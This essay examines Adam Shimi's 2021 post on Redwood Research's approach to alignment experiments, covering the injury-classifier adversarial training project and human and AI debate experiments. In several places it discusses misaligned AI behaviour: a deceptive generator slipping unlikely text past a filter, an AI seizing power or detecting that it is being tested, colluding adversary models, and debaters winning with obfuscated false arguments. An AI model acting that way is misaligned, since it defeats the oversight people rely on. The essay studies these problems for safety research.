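# Adam Shimi's "Redwood's Technique-Focused Epistemic Strategy" (2021)

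## The post and the question it answers

*Redwood's Technique-Focused Epistemic Strategy* is a post by Adam Shimi, a researcher in AI alignment, the field that tries to get AI systems to do what people want. He published it on 12 December 2021 on the Alignment Forum and LessWrong, two linked websites where much of the field discusses its work. Machine-learning engineers who wanted to help with alignment couldn't test solutions on the AI that worried them, because it would be far more capable than anything they could run and nobody knew what it would look like. They did have existing models and a large body of argument about future ones. Shimi asked what an experiment on existing models could teach them that would still be useful once the more capable AI arrived.

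Shimi was writing about a team at Redwood Research, a small nonprofit in Berkeley, California, which was then trying to stop a story-writing language model from describing injuries. Redwood's staff were not worried about violent fan fiction itself, so the purpose of the work needed explaining. Shimi tried to write that explanation as a procedure that other people could follow or criticise.

### Why the usual checks weaken

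Shimi had set out the general problem two months earlier, in October 2021. He compared alignment to curing a disease that has not appeared yet, when there are no patients to examine and no way to find out whether a drug works.

Scientists normally make a claim about the world and then check it against evidence, which can be very indirect. Astronomers, for example, infer a black hole from the light that infalling matter releases. But an AI that nobody has built leaves no traces to observe. Researchers can still test a prediction on a current model and learn something about that model, but they need a further argument to apply the result to a later, more capable system.

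Engineers instead try the best solution they can think of, watch how it fails, fix it and try again, often long before anyone has a theory of why it works. In alignment they can do this only on toy versions of the problem. Shimi adds that a very capable AI might be so dangerous that people get only one chance to apply the solution, in which case they would have to prevent the failure that an engineer would ordinarily learn from.

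Shimi argues that the methods of science and engineering lose their privileged position in alignment. In other fields people can use them without much thought about why they work, but alignment researchers have to argue for the connection to alignment each time. He did not conclude that experiments are useless, and he corrected an earlier draft that had sounded as if he did. He also complained about two opposite mistakes, both easy to make about Redwood's project. Some machine-learning researchers assume that work helps with alignment because it includes experiments, and some critics dismiss an applied result merely because it used current technology.

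How much this should worry anyone depends on whether most of the alignment problem already occurs on a small scale in weaker systems, which was an open question in 2021. If it does, ordinary engineers will run into it and fix much of it for ordinary reasons. In a public Q&A in October 2021, Redwood Research named this as the main factor in how much alignment research by people worried about catastrophe would matter. Shimi's argument applies most strongly to the problems that show up late or not at all in weaker systems.

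### What an epistemic strategy is

Shimi calls the way a piece of research produces knowledge its *epistemic strategy*. He compares a paper to a program that outputs knowledge, and the epistemic strategy to the underlying algorithm, which other programs could reuse. In the familiar strategy from the natural sciences, researchers look at the data, find a good explanation, use it to predict something new, and collect new data to check the prediction.

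Other epistemic strategies involve no experiments. One of Shimi's examples uses Goodhart's law, which says that if you optimise hard for a stand-in measure of what you want, the measure tends to stop tracking what you want. For example, if you wear running shoes only to run, the number of times you put them on tracks how often you run, but if you try to maximise that number, you will spend the day changing shoes instead of running. People use the law to argue that it is hard to specify what an AI should aim at. One objection is that the law assumes a fixed true goal, while human wants keep changing. Shimi replies with a method from theoretical computer science, where a proof that an easy problem is hard also covers harder versions of it, just as someone who can't run five kilometres can't run a marathon. Hitting a fixed target looks easier than hitting a moving one, so if the fixed target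 is hard to hit, the moving one should be too.

Laying the argument out like this lets a critic find its weak point, which is the assumption that the moving target is the harder problem. Shimi grants that people dispute this assumption.

"Redwood's Technique-Focused Epistemic Strategy" is the last of five posts that Adam Shimi, who writes as adamShimi, collected in *Epistemic Cookbook for Alignment*. In these posts, he usually states the steps of somebody's argument and then lists ways to break each one.

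- John Wentworth, another alignment researcher, had proposed a search for what he called selection theorems. In the definition on LessWrong's page *Selection Theorems*, these are results about what kinds of agent win out under selection in a broad class of environments. Shimi, in a post of 18 October 2021, separated proving such a theorem from showing that it applies to a real case, and listed attacks on both: a critic might show that the same selection pressure easily finds agents without the predicted structure, or that selection in practice works differently from the mechanism in the theorem.
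- Steve Byrnes had argued that every alignment proposal must trade safety against capability somewhere, since longer testing before release, for example, costs time and money. Shimi found that Byrnes had left the crucial step implicit, and filled it in: sort the conceivable counterexamples into types and argue that no example of any type can exist. A critic can then win by producing a counterexample that fits none of the types.

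The same treatment of Redwood's strategy came out differently, because Shimi had trouble finding a place where it breaks.

### Redwood Research in late 2021

Redwood was very new at the time. In 2026, on *The inaugural Redwood Research podcast* with Greenblatt, Buck Shlegeris recalled that he and some colleagues had dropped another project in mid-2021 to do experimental safety research. They started with perhaps six people, and their first project was to stop a model from describing injuries. This was before ChatGPT, and they imagined a model that would choose actions and a second model that would reliably catch the bad ones, rather than a chatbot.

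By October 2021 Redwood Research's staff had grown to ten, with Nate Thomas as chief executive and Shlegeris as chief technology officer. Seraphina Nix, the third person from Redwood named in Shimi's post, was on the full-time technical team that Redwood thanked in its description of the injury project. Redwood guessed that only about a hundred people worldwide did alignment research because they feared a catastrophe.

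Redwood called its work applied alignment research, meaning that it would take other people's ideas for aligning AI and find out how to make them work in practice. It did not plan to do much theory itself, and it intended its work for the large AI labs. Redwood's simple model was that a lab will use a reliable alignment technique if the pressure to do so outweighs the inconvenience. It expected applied research to lower the inconvenience, because the lab could hire people who had already tried the technique on a small scale and solved the practical problems. One answer in the October session compares this to a fire drill. Each year the applied researchers would try the best techniques known on the most capable models available, so that they would be in practice when they were needed.

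Someone in the same session asked Redwood to imagine that it was 2027 and the organisation had achieved nothing useful. Redwood replied that it might have executed badly, or that its projects might have failed despite good execution, though a null result can still be helpful. The third possibility, which it called a big risk, was that its projects would succeed but turn out not to matter. To guard against that, a team needs a reason, before it starts, to think that success on the small problem will help with the large one. Skill at machine learning isn't enough. Shimi tries to supply that reason in the post.

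Shimi presents the post as his own interpretation, drawn from conversations with Shlegeris, and warns that it is probably biased towards what seemed most relevant to the two of them. It is not an official statement by Redwood. The collaboration began when Thomas, who had listened to Shimi talk about epistemic strategies, pushed Shimi to send him and Shlegeris a draft. Shlegeris gave feedback, and Nix commented on a draft. Since three people at Redwood were involved, it is reasonable to take the post as a fair picture of how Shlegeris thought at the time. It is weaker evidence about how other staff thought or how Redwood made its decisions.

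### Starting from the technique

Shimi sorts the things an alignment experiment could be about under three words.

- A *task* is what we want an aligned AI to do. His example is learning what killing means and not doing it.
- An *issue* is what might go wrong with an AI, such as deception.
- A *technique* is a proposed method for getting the AI to do the task and avoid the issues.

His main example of a technique is adversarial training, which was Shlegeris's favourite and the one behind the injury project. Ordinary training makes a model good on typical inputs but doesn't establish how it will behave on rare and strange ones. This is a serious problem where one failure could be catastrophic, in what Ziegler, Nix and colleagues (2022) call high-stakes settings in Redwood's paper on the project. In adversarial training, an adversary searches for inputs on which the model fails badly, an overseer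 judges whether each of the model's outputs is acceptable, and the developers train the model on the failures. Then the adversary tries again. If a capable adversary keeps searching and finds no failures, the developers have some reason to trust the model on inputs that nobody tried.

Shimi describes a form of the technique in which the adversary is itself a trained model. In October, Redwood acknowledged that the simple form, in which people think up the difficult inputs, would not be enough for AI more capable than people, but it gave two reasons for practising it anyway. First, researchers can't tell whether a more advanced version is an improvement unless they have a well-executed simple version to compare it against, and Redwood thought that machine-learning papers often get this wrong. Second, the two forms share many practical problems, and people can move fairly smoothly from working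 unaided to using software that helps them find failures.

Redwood also said the advanced form might not work at all if the adversary and the main model can collude, because the adversary may not expose failures that it could. Collusion seems more likely if developers can afford to train a very capable model from scratch only a few times, because the two models would then be closely related. Redwood responded that its research is most useful if such collusion doesn't happen, which is a substantial assumption.

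Shimi's second example is debate, in which two AI models argue for opposing answers to a question and a judge picks the winner. The hope is that honesty is the best strategy, so that training the models to win also trains them to be honest. A judge who could not answer the question alone might still be able to tell which side's case withstood scrutiny. Researchers can try to test by experiment whether honest debaters do win.

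Both techniques were described by their inventors as machine-learning problems, with a rough set-up and a quantity for training to optimise, but in 2021 nobody could train all the parts. Adversarial training lacked a good enough adversary and overseer, and debate lacked sufficiently advanced debaters. Shimi remarks that studying either technique would be straightforward machine-learning work if those parts were available.

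When he first talked to Shlegeris, Shimi assumed that researchers would start from a task or an issue, build a simpler version that current models could handle, and then defend the analogy. For example, someone worried about deception would set up a small model that deceives, find a cure, and argue that its deception resembles what a much more capable model would do. The strategy would depend almost entirely on that argument. Shlegeris instead thought in terms of techniques, which confused Shimi for a while. On this view, the experiment should preserve the procedure, with an adversary, a model and an overseer interacting as they would in the real case. The task can then be almost anything of suitable difficulty. Avoiding injuries in stories qualified because the language models of 2021 could learn to do it, though not trivially.

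Redwood's statements from October only partly support Shimi's reading. When someone asked which gap between theory and practice the work was meant to close, Redwood named the family of techniques that train a model on data chosen to bring out its bad behaviour. But when someone else asked how the injury project would help with superintelligent AI, Redwood gave two reasons. The first was that part of the alignment problem for superintelligent AI is analogous to the problem in the project, and the second was that getting better at this kind of solution is useful. The first reason is an analogy between problems, which is what Shimi had initially expected to find. He concedes that the task often has to be simplified too, but insists that the main analogy is with the technique. Probably Redwood relied on both reasons, and Shimi wrote about the one that had surprised him.

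In outline, the strategy he arrived at has four steps:

1. Choose a technique that looks promising for alignment and that can take the form of a machine-learning problem. (Shimi leaves aside how to choose well, which he thinks depends on many subtle conceptual arguments.)
2. Replace the parts that current technology can't supply with stand-ins, meaning humans, programs or current models, and simplify the task where the stand-ins require it.
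3. Solve the simplified problem by ordinary machine-learning work.
4. Extract what the attempt taught. If the problem resisted, the team has found a difficult part of the technique; if the team solved it, they have found a part that they can build now and get better at building.

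## Turning a technique into an experiment

### Writing the technique as a machine-learning problem

A lot of sensible advice about AI, such as "find out what the system wants before you release it", is too vague to turn into an experiment. An engineer can't start work on it until somebody specifies which models take part, what each of them sees and produces, and what number training should push up or down. Shimi asks for roughly this much detail, in the form of a set of roles and a loss function, which is the quantity that training tries to minimize. Adversarial training and debate both meet this requirement.

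*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) describes debate as a game in which two sides state their answers and then take turns making short statements. Training pushes each debater to raise its chance of winning. The rules don't require debaters to have a particular level of capability, or even to be neural networks, so a researcher can replace either one with a person or a simple program without changing the game.

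*Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability* (Ziegler, Nix and colleagues, 2022) calls for measuring both how well the model does its ordinary job on average and whether it ever does the one thing it must never do. The paper also assumes an overseer who can reliably recognise that failure but is too expensive to consult about every output. For example, a company could pay people to look closely at tens of thousands of outputs during training, but not at hundreds of millions once the model is in use, so by then the model has to avoid the failure without help.

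Shimi leaves aside how to choose a technique. In its October 2021 Q&A, Redwood said it would ask how far some fundamental limit holds back the class of techniques, and whether that class is likely to be useful for highly capable systems or is a dead end. Step one doesn't help answer either question, because a dead end can be written as a machine-learning problem just as easily as a good idea.

### Filling the roles

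For step two, Shimi names four kinds of stand-in (humans, hard-coded search, current models on an easier task, and other hard-coded tools) and gives examples of each, but he says little about what each one distorts. Much of that is clear from the experiments.

People are the obvious substitute for a model that doesn't exist yet. In the injury project they played both the adversary and the overseer, and in later debate experiments they played every part. People could already do things that 2021 models did badly, such as judging whether a vague sentence implies an injury, so the experiment could keep a fairly realistic task. Daniel Ziegler, who led Redwood's adversarial training team, defended this choice in an interview on episode 17 of the AI safety research podcast AXRP (2022). He thought researchers would eventually have to face tasks where nobody can write down exactly what they want.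 If a program could check for failures automatically, researchers would also be tempted to run it an enormous number of times, which they probably couldn't do in the real case.

However, Irving and colleagues point out that human debaters may be inclined to tell the truth when trained models wouldn't be, so in their experiments they assign one debater to lie. People are also slow and expensive, and Ziegler found that Redwood's paid attackers relied on a few tricks.

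The experiment distorts the overseer's role most. Almost anyone can tell whether a sentence describes an injury, but people may be unable to judge the plans of an AI that understands far more than they do. Ziegler treats oversight as one of the two main pieces of the alignment problem, along with rare but catastrophic failures. An experiment with human overseers and an easy task tests only for rare failures, so even a perfect result would make no progress on oversight.

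Hard-coded search can replace a model that is too difficult to train directly. Shimi's example from the injury project is rejection sampling, in which a short program keeps drawing sentences from the generator until the classifier accepts one. Shlegeris gave him another example, in which researchers couldn't train a model to choose the best action but could train one to estimate how good an action was, and then search for a decent one. Shimi notes that this works less well when there are a vast number of possible actions, because the search may miss some that a fully trained model would have found.

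Search more or less preserves the intended behaviour, but it changes how the system fails. Suppose a classifier accepts 1% of injurious sentences and 75% of harmless ones. If 1 in 40 of the generator's sentences is injurious, about 1 in 3,000 accepted sentences will be. But if the prompt leads into a knife fight and 19 in 20 sentences are injurious, the program will keep drawing sentences until one passes, and about 1 in 5 accepted sentences will be injurious. Ziegler and colleagues therefore gave extra weight to such prompts when they estimated the filtered system's failure rate.

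A single model trained to satisfy the classifier would have a different weakness. Under Goodhart's law, its training would favour any sentences that the classifier wrongly accepts. Rejection sampling doesn't change the generator, so the generator never learns to exploit the classifier, and the experiment can't show how bad that problem would be.

Other hard-coded tools can stand in for an AI that does some skilled job within the technique. Shlegeris gave the example of a component that writes a document explaining what a given neuron (one small unit of a neural network) does. Nobody could build that component in 2021, but researchers could substitute the interpretability tools they had, such as saliency maps, which mark the parts of an input that most affect a model's output. Shimi says one would hope to have AIs write such tools in the long run.

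The injury project gave its human attackers a saliency map. The software measured how strongly the classifier's score would respond to a small change in the numbers representing each word, and highlighted the most influential words in yellow. An attacker could then click on a word and see plausible replacements, sorted by how far each would lower the score. This keeps an important feature of the imagined technique, which is that a person uses information from inside the model to find its failures. But the highlighting only shows which words to change in one particular text. It doesn't explain why the model responds as it does, so an experiment with saliency maps probably understates what a good explainer would contribute.

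### Debate with a few pixels

Shimi gives the 2018 debate experiment as an example of using current models on an easier task. The language models of the time couldn't hold a useful debate, so Irving and colleagues replaced the question with a picture of a handwritten digit and the arguments with pixels. They also needed debaters who were stronger than the judge in some respect, but had no models that could think better than a person, so they gave the debaters more information than the judge.

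They first trained the judge, a neural network, to recognise a digit from a few of its nonzero pixels chosen at random. It got 59.4% right with six pixels and 48.2% with four. In the debate, both debaters saw the whole picture. One named the true digit and the other a false one, and they took turns revealing a pixel to the judge, which saw nothing else of the picture. They couldn't lie about a pixel, but the liar could pick misleading ones. The judge chose whichever of the two digits fitted the revealed pixels better. It chose the true one 88.9% of the time with six pixels and 85.2% with four.

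Part of this rise comes from the rules. The judge alone had to choose among ten digits, while in the debate it compared only two, although the liar could try all nine false digits and needed only one to succeed. Irving and colleagues also ran a version in which the liar didn't have to name a digit in advance, the judge chose among all ten, and any wrong choice counted as a win for the liar. The judge was then right 74.4% of the time with six pixels and 59.7% with four. Honesty still had an advantage, but the gain over random pixels fell from 29.5 to 15 percentage points with six pixels and from 37 to 11.5 with four. Irving and colleagues consider the version in which the liar names a digit in advance closer to real debate, where a debater who changes their story should lose.

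Only the judge was a trained network, although Shimi describes the debaters as machine-learning models. The debaters were a search program that played out 10,000 possible continuations before each move and could run the judge on any of them. Irving and colleagues used search because the game was simple enough for it, and they describe it as modelling debaters that make no generalisation errors. The experiment therefore tests whether honesty wins when both sides play almost perfectly against a known judge, but not whether training would produce such debaters, which is much of what anyone would want to know before using debate.

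Irving and colleagues kept the judge fixed during the debates, because training it together with the debaters would have required the right answers, which debate is supposed to do without. They also let debaters reveal only nonzero pixels, which seems to have caused some of the judge's errors. The successful lies were mostly claims that the digit was an 8 or a 9, and a 5 was particularly easy to pass off as an 8, probably because an honest debater couldn't refute an 8 by showing an empty spot where an 8 would have ink. A designer might mistake these errors for a weakness of debate, when they may come from the pixel rule.

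### The injury project

Redwood began the injury project in August 2021. The system received three sentences of a story and had to write one more without introducing a new injury or making an existing one worse. Ziegler and colleagues chose injuries because the task was simple enough that people without special training could recognise a failure, and the team could aim for a level of reliability that machine-learning researchers rarely study. Defining an injury still took a surprising number of rules. It had to be at least as bad as a bruise or a cut. Illness and death counted, but damage to skeletons and robots did not, so the labellers had to ask about unclear cases such as vampires and the Terminator.

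| Role in adversarial training | Who or what filled it |
|---|---|
| Model under attack | A classifier that scored each new sentence for how likely it was to be injurious |
| Adversary | Redwood's team members, in Shimi's account; in the final experiment mostly paid contractors, helped by software |
| Overseer | Labellers, mostly paid contractors, with Redwood's staff correcting mistakes |
| Cautious policy (the finished system, which should do its job without the forbidden failure) | An unchanged story generator, with rejection sampling to discard whatever the classifier refused |

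Redwood did try using a model as the adversary. It was hard to reward, because only a person could tell whether the classifier had missed an injury. If a model could tell reliably, Redwood should have been using it as the classifier. The team instead trained two classifiers on somewhat different data and rewarded a language model for writing text on which they disagreed. Often they disagreed because one classifier had raised a false alarm, rather than because the other had missed an injury, and the texts became repetitive. Ziegler later accepted, in AXRP, that the argument against a model adversary was a little overstated, because a model could still find promising cases for people to label.

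Redwood Research published Shlegeris's plan for the project in September 2021. It had two stages. In the first, the team would train the classifier and use it as a filter, until nobody could find a prompt that gave the filtered system a noticeable chance of describing an injury. The filter also had to leave the writing about as good as before. Human readers who compared a filtered sentence with an unfiltered one should prefer the filtered one about half the time. (Without a condition like this, a classifier could score perfectly by rejecting everything.)

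Filtering takes a lot of compute, because the generator and the classifier may have to run many times for one sentence. The team therefore planned a second stage, in which it would distil the filtered system into a single generator, probably by rewarding the generator when its output passed the classifier. Shlegeris expected progress on distillation to be much easier to measure, since the team could check each sentence with the classifier instead of paying a person to read it. Shimi wrote in December 2021 that Redwood had trained a distilled version, but the published experiment uses only the filter. By May 2022 the team had decided that distillation mattered less than it had thought, because the main benefit was saving compute and there was probably an easier way to do that.

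Shlegeris didn't expect to use these exact methods on a very capable AI, and he said the full problem would need techniques that the models of the day weren't smart enough for. He thought the methods might become early steps towards those techniques. He also gave a version of the fire-drill argument, which is that at every point on the way to human-level AI, people should be able to guarantee the worst-case behaviour of the most powerful existing systems.

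### Where the likeness lies

Redwood's Q&A gives some support to Shimi's view that the main analogy is with the technique. It compares the injury project to earlier research that trained a model to summarise text from human preferences. That research was useful, even to someone with no interest in summaries, because it sorted out basic questions about training on human feedback.

But Shlegeris's own case for the project starts from a similarity between problems. He wrote that there might one day be a powerful system that must never do certain things, such as kill everyone or deceive its creators. Developers might have a slow but trustworthy check, perhaps a person thinking carefully about each output. They would then want a fast classifier that imitates the check and errs on the side of caution, and after that a single model that has learned the same caution. This description of the problem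 already contains the parts of the solution, since the slow check is the overseer and the last model is the cautious policy. At this level of abstraction, it makes little difference whether we call the technique or the problem analogous.

In May 2022 Redwood described how its teams choose projects, again starting from problems. They imagine themselves or their colleagues working in the safety department of an organisation building transformative AI, and ask what research done now those people would find most helpful. They consider it useful to design challenges "analogous to the future problems" that they expect to meet and can study with current technology. They added that this work might differ considerably from the work that would do most to make current AI safe.

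The difference matters when the team decides what counts as a failure. In one of Shlegeris's examples from Redwood Research, some priests turn their deadly spells on a character called Fil, and the generator continues: "A few did. And they were successful." The natural reading is that something bad happened to Fil, but some of the classifiers rated the continuation safe. Shlegeris suspected that the models hadn't understood it. When he gave the passage to the generator and to a smaller version of GPT-3, they continued the story as if Fil were fine, while the largest GPT-3 model understood that he had been harmed. Shlegeris decided not to count the case as an egregious failure.

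Shlegeris wasn't sure that this was right. If the worry is an AI that does harm on purpose, then harm that the model didn't understand doesn't matter. But one might also want an AI that does only what it can tell is safe, and then a classifier should reject anything it finds confusing, including the sentence in question. Adversarial training uses the same adversary and overseer under either rule, so it can't settle the question. Shlegeris could settle it only by deciding which future danger the injuries were supposed to represent. Even then, he needed a threshold for how often the generator must continue as if someone had been hurt to count as having understood.

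The team also had to decide which attacks to accept. The classifier's job was to filter one particular generator, so the team could have accepted only attacks that this generator was likely to write. Instead, it let contractors write whatever they liked, partly because an extra constraint would have made their work harder. Ziegler also told AXRP that a deceptive generator, one that behaved well in training while pursuing some other aim, could choose to start writing unlikely things to get past the filter. The story generator wasn't deceptive, but the team expected this problem in the real case and designed part of the experiment around it.

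Shimi's claim therefore needs a qualification. The technique supplies the roles, but a designer also has to specify which features of the future problem the task must keep. Ziegler puts it better when he speaks of "many different axes of analogousness", some of which a team keeps while relaxing others. Redwood kept a criterion that only people could apply and a failure that could turn up anywhere, but relaxed the difficulty of judging the output. After the project, Ziegler still wanted to use adversarial training, but on a task where a model could fail only through competent, deliberate action, not by misreading a sentence.

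## Reading the result, and how it can mislead

Shimi's last step is to work out what the attempt taught, and he expects one of two kinds of knowledge from it.

If the team fails to solve the simplified problem, it can't simply blame weak models, because the stand-ins already do the jobs that current models can't. Shimi infers that the technique may have a core difficulty that would remain even if somebody later built the missing parts. Finding that difficulty helps the team understand the technique better and gives theorists a specific problem to work on. They may even be able to show that a whole class of similar failures can't happen. But the inference can be wrong, because a team can also fail through bad execution or because a stand-in caused the trouble.

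If the team succeeds, it knows that it can build that part of the technique, what is tricky about it, and roughly how far its methods extend. Shimi admits that this knowledge is harder for outsiders to see. He values it because he thinks alignment will be solved when somebody implements a working proposal, which may be long after somebody thinks of one, and the implementers may be racing other developers. This is close to Redwood's fire-drill argument.

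Neither outcome proves that a technique is safe. Shimi says that fixing the problem researchers found in debate would not show that debate is enough to align an AI.

### Debates between people

For the first kind of knowledge, Shimi points to experiments in which people played both the debaters and the judge. Beth Barnes, Paul Christiano, Long Ouyang and Geoffrey Irving worked on these at OpenAI in the second half of 2019. They started from the problem that paying a physicist according to how good her answers look to a layperson encourages lazy and wrong answers. An AI trained on laypeople's ratings has the same incentive, so rules that get honest answers out of human experts might also help with AI.

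The questions came from *Thinking Physics*, a book of short but confusing problems. One problem is whether the water level rises, falls or stays the same when a floating ice cube with a large air bubble in it melts. One debater argued honestly for the right answer and the other for a clearly worse one. The researchers wanted judges to pick the right answer more than 90% of the time after spending at most ten minutes on the debate.

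At first the debaters wrote whatever they liked, and the debates didn't work reliably even with smart, motivated judges who spent about an hour on them. The dishonest debater could ignore an awkward question, pretend not to understand it, or break the problem down in a misleading way and fill in the pieces with statements that were individually true. So the researchers gave the debates more structure. Each debater supported an answer with smaller claims, the opponent objected to some of them, and the next round dealt with only one of the disputed claims. By the last round, the judge should have had only a small question to decide.

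This structure made a different problem easier to see. Suppose the dishonest debater claims that there are five primes between 0 and 10, when there are four (2, 3, 5 and 7). He splits this into two claims, that there are three primes between 0 and 5 and that there are two between 5 and 10. He lists 2, 3 and 5 if you challenge the first claim, and 5 and 7 if you challenge the second. Each claim is true if "between" includes the endpoints. He has counted 5 twice, but the debate only follows the claim you challenged.

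In the physics debates, the debaters had about 250 characters to describe unfamiliar concepts, and their phrases could be ambiguous. "The displacement due to the iceberg" could refer to the ice alone or to the ice and the air inside it, and it could mean either the volume of ice under the water or the amount of water that the iceberg's weight displaces. The judge couldn't just penalise ambiguity, because honest debaters were ambiguous too.

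The researchers responded by adding cross-examination. A debater can question several copies of the opponent, which aren't allowed to communicate with each other, and show the judge their answers. In the primes example, the dishonest debater has to say whether "between 5 and 10" includes 5. If he says it doesn't, his second claim is false. If he says it does, the honest debater can attack the way he added the two halves together. The judge can also see if his copies disagree.

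There is also a theoretical argument for the change. The original debate paper showed that, with ideal debaters and a judge limited to modest computation, debate can settle any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory. Cross-examination extends this to NEXP, a class thought to be much larger, which includes problems whose solutions are far too long for the judge to read. In practice, the researchers found cross-examination promising on several examples.

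### Arguments too long to check

The proofs assumed that debaters have unlimited computing power. By the end of 2020, Barnes and Christiano had found that this assumption mattered a great deal. A dishonest debater could often build a long argument for a false conclusion. Both debaters would know that a step was wrong, but neither would know which one. Barnes and Christiano called this an obfuscated argument.

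If an argument has 1,000 steps and one is false, a judge who checks 20 steps at random will miss the false one 98% of the time. The honest debater was supposed to solve this by pointing to the false step, but she can't do that if she can't find it. She can only say that there is probably a mistake somewhere, and a dishonest debater can say the same about a long argument that is correct.

Barnes and Christiano illustrate the problem with RSA-2048, a 617-digit number known not to be prime. The honest debater runs a test that shows this and gives a proof that the test works. The dishonest debater picks a suitable number X and claims that RSA-2048 has no prime factor less than X and none greater than X. At least one of these claims must be false, but the honest debater would have to know something about the factors to say which. A judge could probably learn to distrust this argument, since it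 looks different from the honest one. The physics arguments were harder to tell apart, and as far as the researchers could tell, they could construct an obfuscated argument for every physics question they had been studying.

They concluded that if debaters have limited computing power, you can trust only conclusions the honest debater could verify with her own resources. In the theoretical version, the class of problems debate can solve shrinks from NEXP to MA, which roughly means problems where the debaters can write out the whole proof for the judge to check. Debate might still help with arguments too long for an unaided person, but much of the original hope was that nobody would need to check the whole argument.

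Irving and others had raised the general problem years earlier, but the experiments showed that people could produce such arguments in ordinary language and about ordinary physics. They could do so in both free-form and structured debates, which makes it less likely that the difficulty came from one set of rules. However, the team hadn't systematically tested whether other experts could find the flaws in the arguments, so it is unclear how hard they were to find.

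Shimi mentions a "particularly nasty strategy" of dishonest debaters without naming it, and it isn't certain whether he meant ambiguity or obfuscated arguments. He says the researchers then tried to change the rules to discourage it, which fits ambiguity, since cross-examination was added to address that. He also says it came from the latest debate experiments, which fits obfuscated arguments, for which Barnes and Christiano had no fix.

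The second problem is the better example for his purposes because it lasted. Barnes and Christiano expected machine-learning experiments or theory to be more useful for the next stage than more debates between people. One idea was to find a way to trust what a model has learned from data, even when there may be no step-by-step argument for it. Barnes discussed one such method, imitative generalization, as an addition to debate in an interview with Filan (2021). In 2025, Marie Buhl, Jacob Pfau, Benjamin Hilton and Irving sketched a safety case, which is a structured argument that an AI trained through debate would be safe enough to use. It still depended on a solution to obfuscated arguments.

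Jonah Brown-Cohen, Irving and Georgios Piliouras proposed a partial solution the same year. In their version, one AI breaks a claim into parts and the other estimates how likely each part is to be true, without having to find the flaw. They proved that an honest debater can win without much more computation than its opponent if the conclusion doesn't depend on tiny changes in those estimates. A long argument in which every step has to hold may not meet that condition.

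A difficulty that a few people ran into while arguing about icebergs was still shaping the theory about five years later. I take this as evidence only that the human experiment found a problem that better models don't obviously remove, not that trained debaters will use obfuscated arguments.

### Is the strategy hard to break?

Shimi identifies no definite way for this strategy to fail. If the simplified problem is too hard or too easy, he says, the team still learns something relevant and can adjust the next experiment. He suspects this strategy differs from his earlier cases in that it builds skill at aligning AI rather than an argument. A round that teaches little can still suggest a better one.

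This is a fair description, but it protects the strategy from criticism partly by setting a low standard for success. Unlike an argument, which fails if one of its premises is false, a programme of practice can go on producing some skill for years when a different programme would have produced much more. The four steps include no way for the team to find this out.

Shimi leaves aside the choice of technique, which is an obvious weak point. The debate work suggests that a team can choose poorly and still learn something useful. Obfuscated arguments also cause trouble for iterated amplification, a technique in which a model answers a hard question by splitting it into easier ones. The model may split a question into parts it can't answer, and you can't always distinguish a bad split from a good one without checking the whole tree of sub-questions. A team that had given up on debate could therefore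 still have used the finding. But a team can't count on that in advance, and if its technique is a dead end, the practical skills it gained may be worth much less.

A stand-in can also create problems that the real system wouldn't have. An AI is simple to cross-examine because you can put the question to an earlier copy of it. You can't copy a person, so one version of the human rules put debaters in teams of two. One partner tried to tell which of two answers came from the opponent's partner, and a correct guess won the debate. A reader pointed out that a team with less than a 50% chance of convincing the judge should therefore call a cross-examination and guess. Fixing this loophole would teach you little about debate between AIs, because it comes from using people.

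Stand-ins can also hide difficulties. The human experiments assigned one debater to be honest, and the judge could assume that at least one debater never lied. This setup is reasonable for testing whether honesty wins when both sides play well. But two models early in training might both be dishonest, and a judge who rewards only complete honesty gives them no reason to become slightly more honest. People playing the honest role can't reveal this problem, because they already behave the way training is supposed to make models behave. The researchers acknowledged that they hadn't resolved it.

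Shimi could reply that the next round would use models and expose what the people had hidden. That works only if somebody remembers which parts were artificial and chooses the next experiment accordingly. The one comment under his post makes a related point: a team needs a lot of human guidance to avoid trying variations on the same not-quite-right ideas, or a hundred ideas that are definitely wrong. The commenter expected the average research group to need a push to mix things up, but thought that Redwood's people were smart and looked forward to what they would do next. LessWrong's *Redwood Research* page, which lists posts about the organisation, shows no further comments on Shimi's post, so there seems to be no public reply from Redwood's staff there. (The commenter calls Redwood "they", and so was probably not one of them.)

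The debate team partly answered this worry by saying beforehand what would count as a negative result. Ideally, it would be a clear problem showing why debate can't work for some class of questions, or at least a question and a dishonest strategy that reliably beat the honest debater. A standard like that makes it harder to keep adjusting the rules forever and call each adjustment progress.

### Honest mistakes

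Christiano made the fullest case for the injury project in November 2021, a month before Shimi's post. He had proposed the project and sat on Redwood's board, and he warned readers that he might be biased in its favour.

Like Ziegler, he treats oversight and rare but catastrophic failures as separate problems. He spent most of his time on oversight, but thought the injury project was relevant to catastrophic failures, particularly those of a deceptive AI that waits until it can do serious harm. Adversarial training would present such an AI with simulated chances to seize power. If it misbehaves in a simulation, nobody gets hurt, and the developers can correct it or at least learn that they have a problem.

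He thinks looking for a story in which the classifier misses an obvious injury is a surprisingly good analogy for looking for a situation in which an AI would deliberately kill everyone. In both cases, the right behaviour should be extremely easy for the model, since it needs to learn almost nothing new about the world, but ordinary training doesn't make it reliable on rare inputs. Too much caution also does little harm in either case, because most inputs are obviously safe. The classifier can reject many harmless sentences in risky stories without losing much.

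The main weakness of the analogy is that the injury model makes "honest mistakes" rather than waiting for a chance to misbehave. A deceptive AI would have a reason to look for signs that it was being tested, so its failures could be much harder to find. Christiano thought this difference reduced the project's value, but by closer to 2x than 100x, for two reasons. The project was at an early stage, when it makes sense to work on an easier version of the problem, and its human adversaries used machine-learning tools that could improve along with the models.

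The 2x is his guess. It seems plausible to me for the skills needed to run a large search for failures. I am less sure about the search methods, because a method that finds confused models may not find deceptive ones.

Christiano ultimately wanted every leading lab to have a large department whose job was to make its models misbehave. The department could use implausible situations and remove the usual safety limits, and it would grow quickly as AI became more dangerous. Like Redwood, he wanted teams to practise for years beforehand. When a reader asked whether this could happen within ten years, he said teams of twenty or more people at leading labs were pretty realistic.

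He didn't think such departments would be enough. A model much smarter than the people testing it could cause harm too subtle for them to notice, which is the oversight problem again. It is also unclear whether developers should train on the failures they find, since the model might learn to pass those particular tests. Someone would also need to test the testers, for example by planting problems to see whether they catch them.

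### What counts as learning something

The same month, Shimi took one side in a forum dispute about how much experiments on current models can reveal about alignment. The other side defended the views of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit known for its pessimism about alignment. To clarify the disagreement, Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning researcher, predicted, and offered to bet, that people at MIRI would find almost any experimental result less informative than he did and would think almost none were worth the effort.

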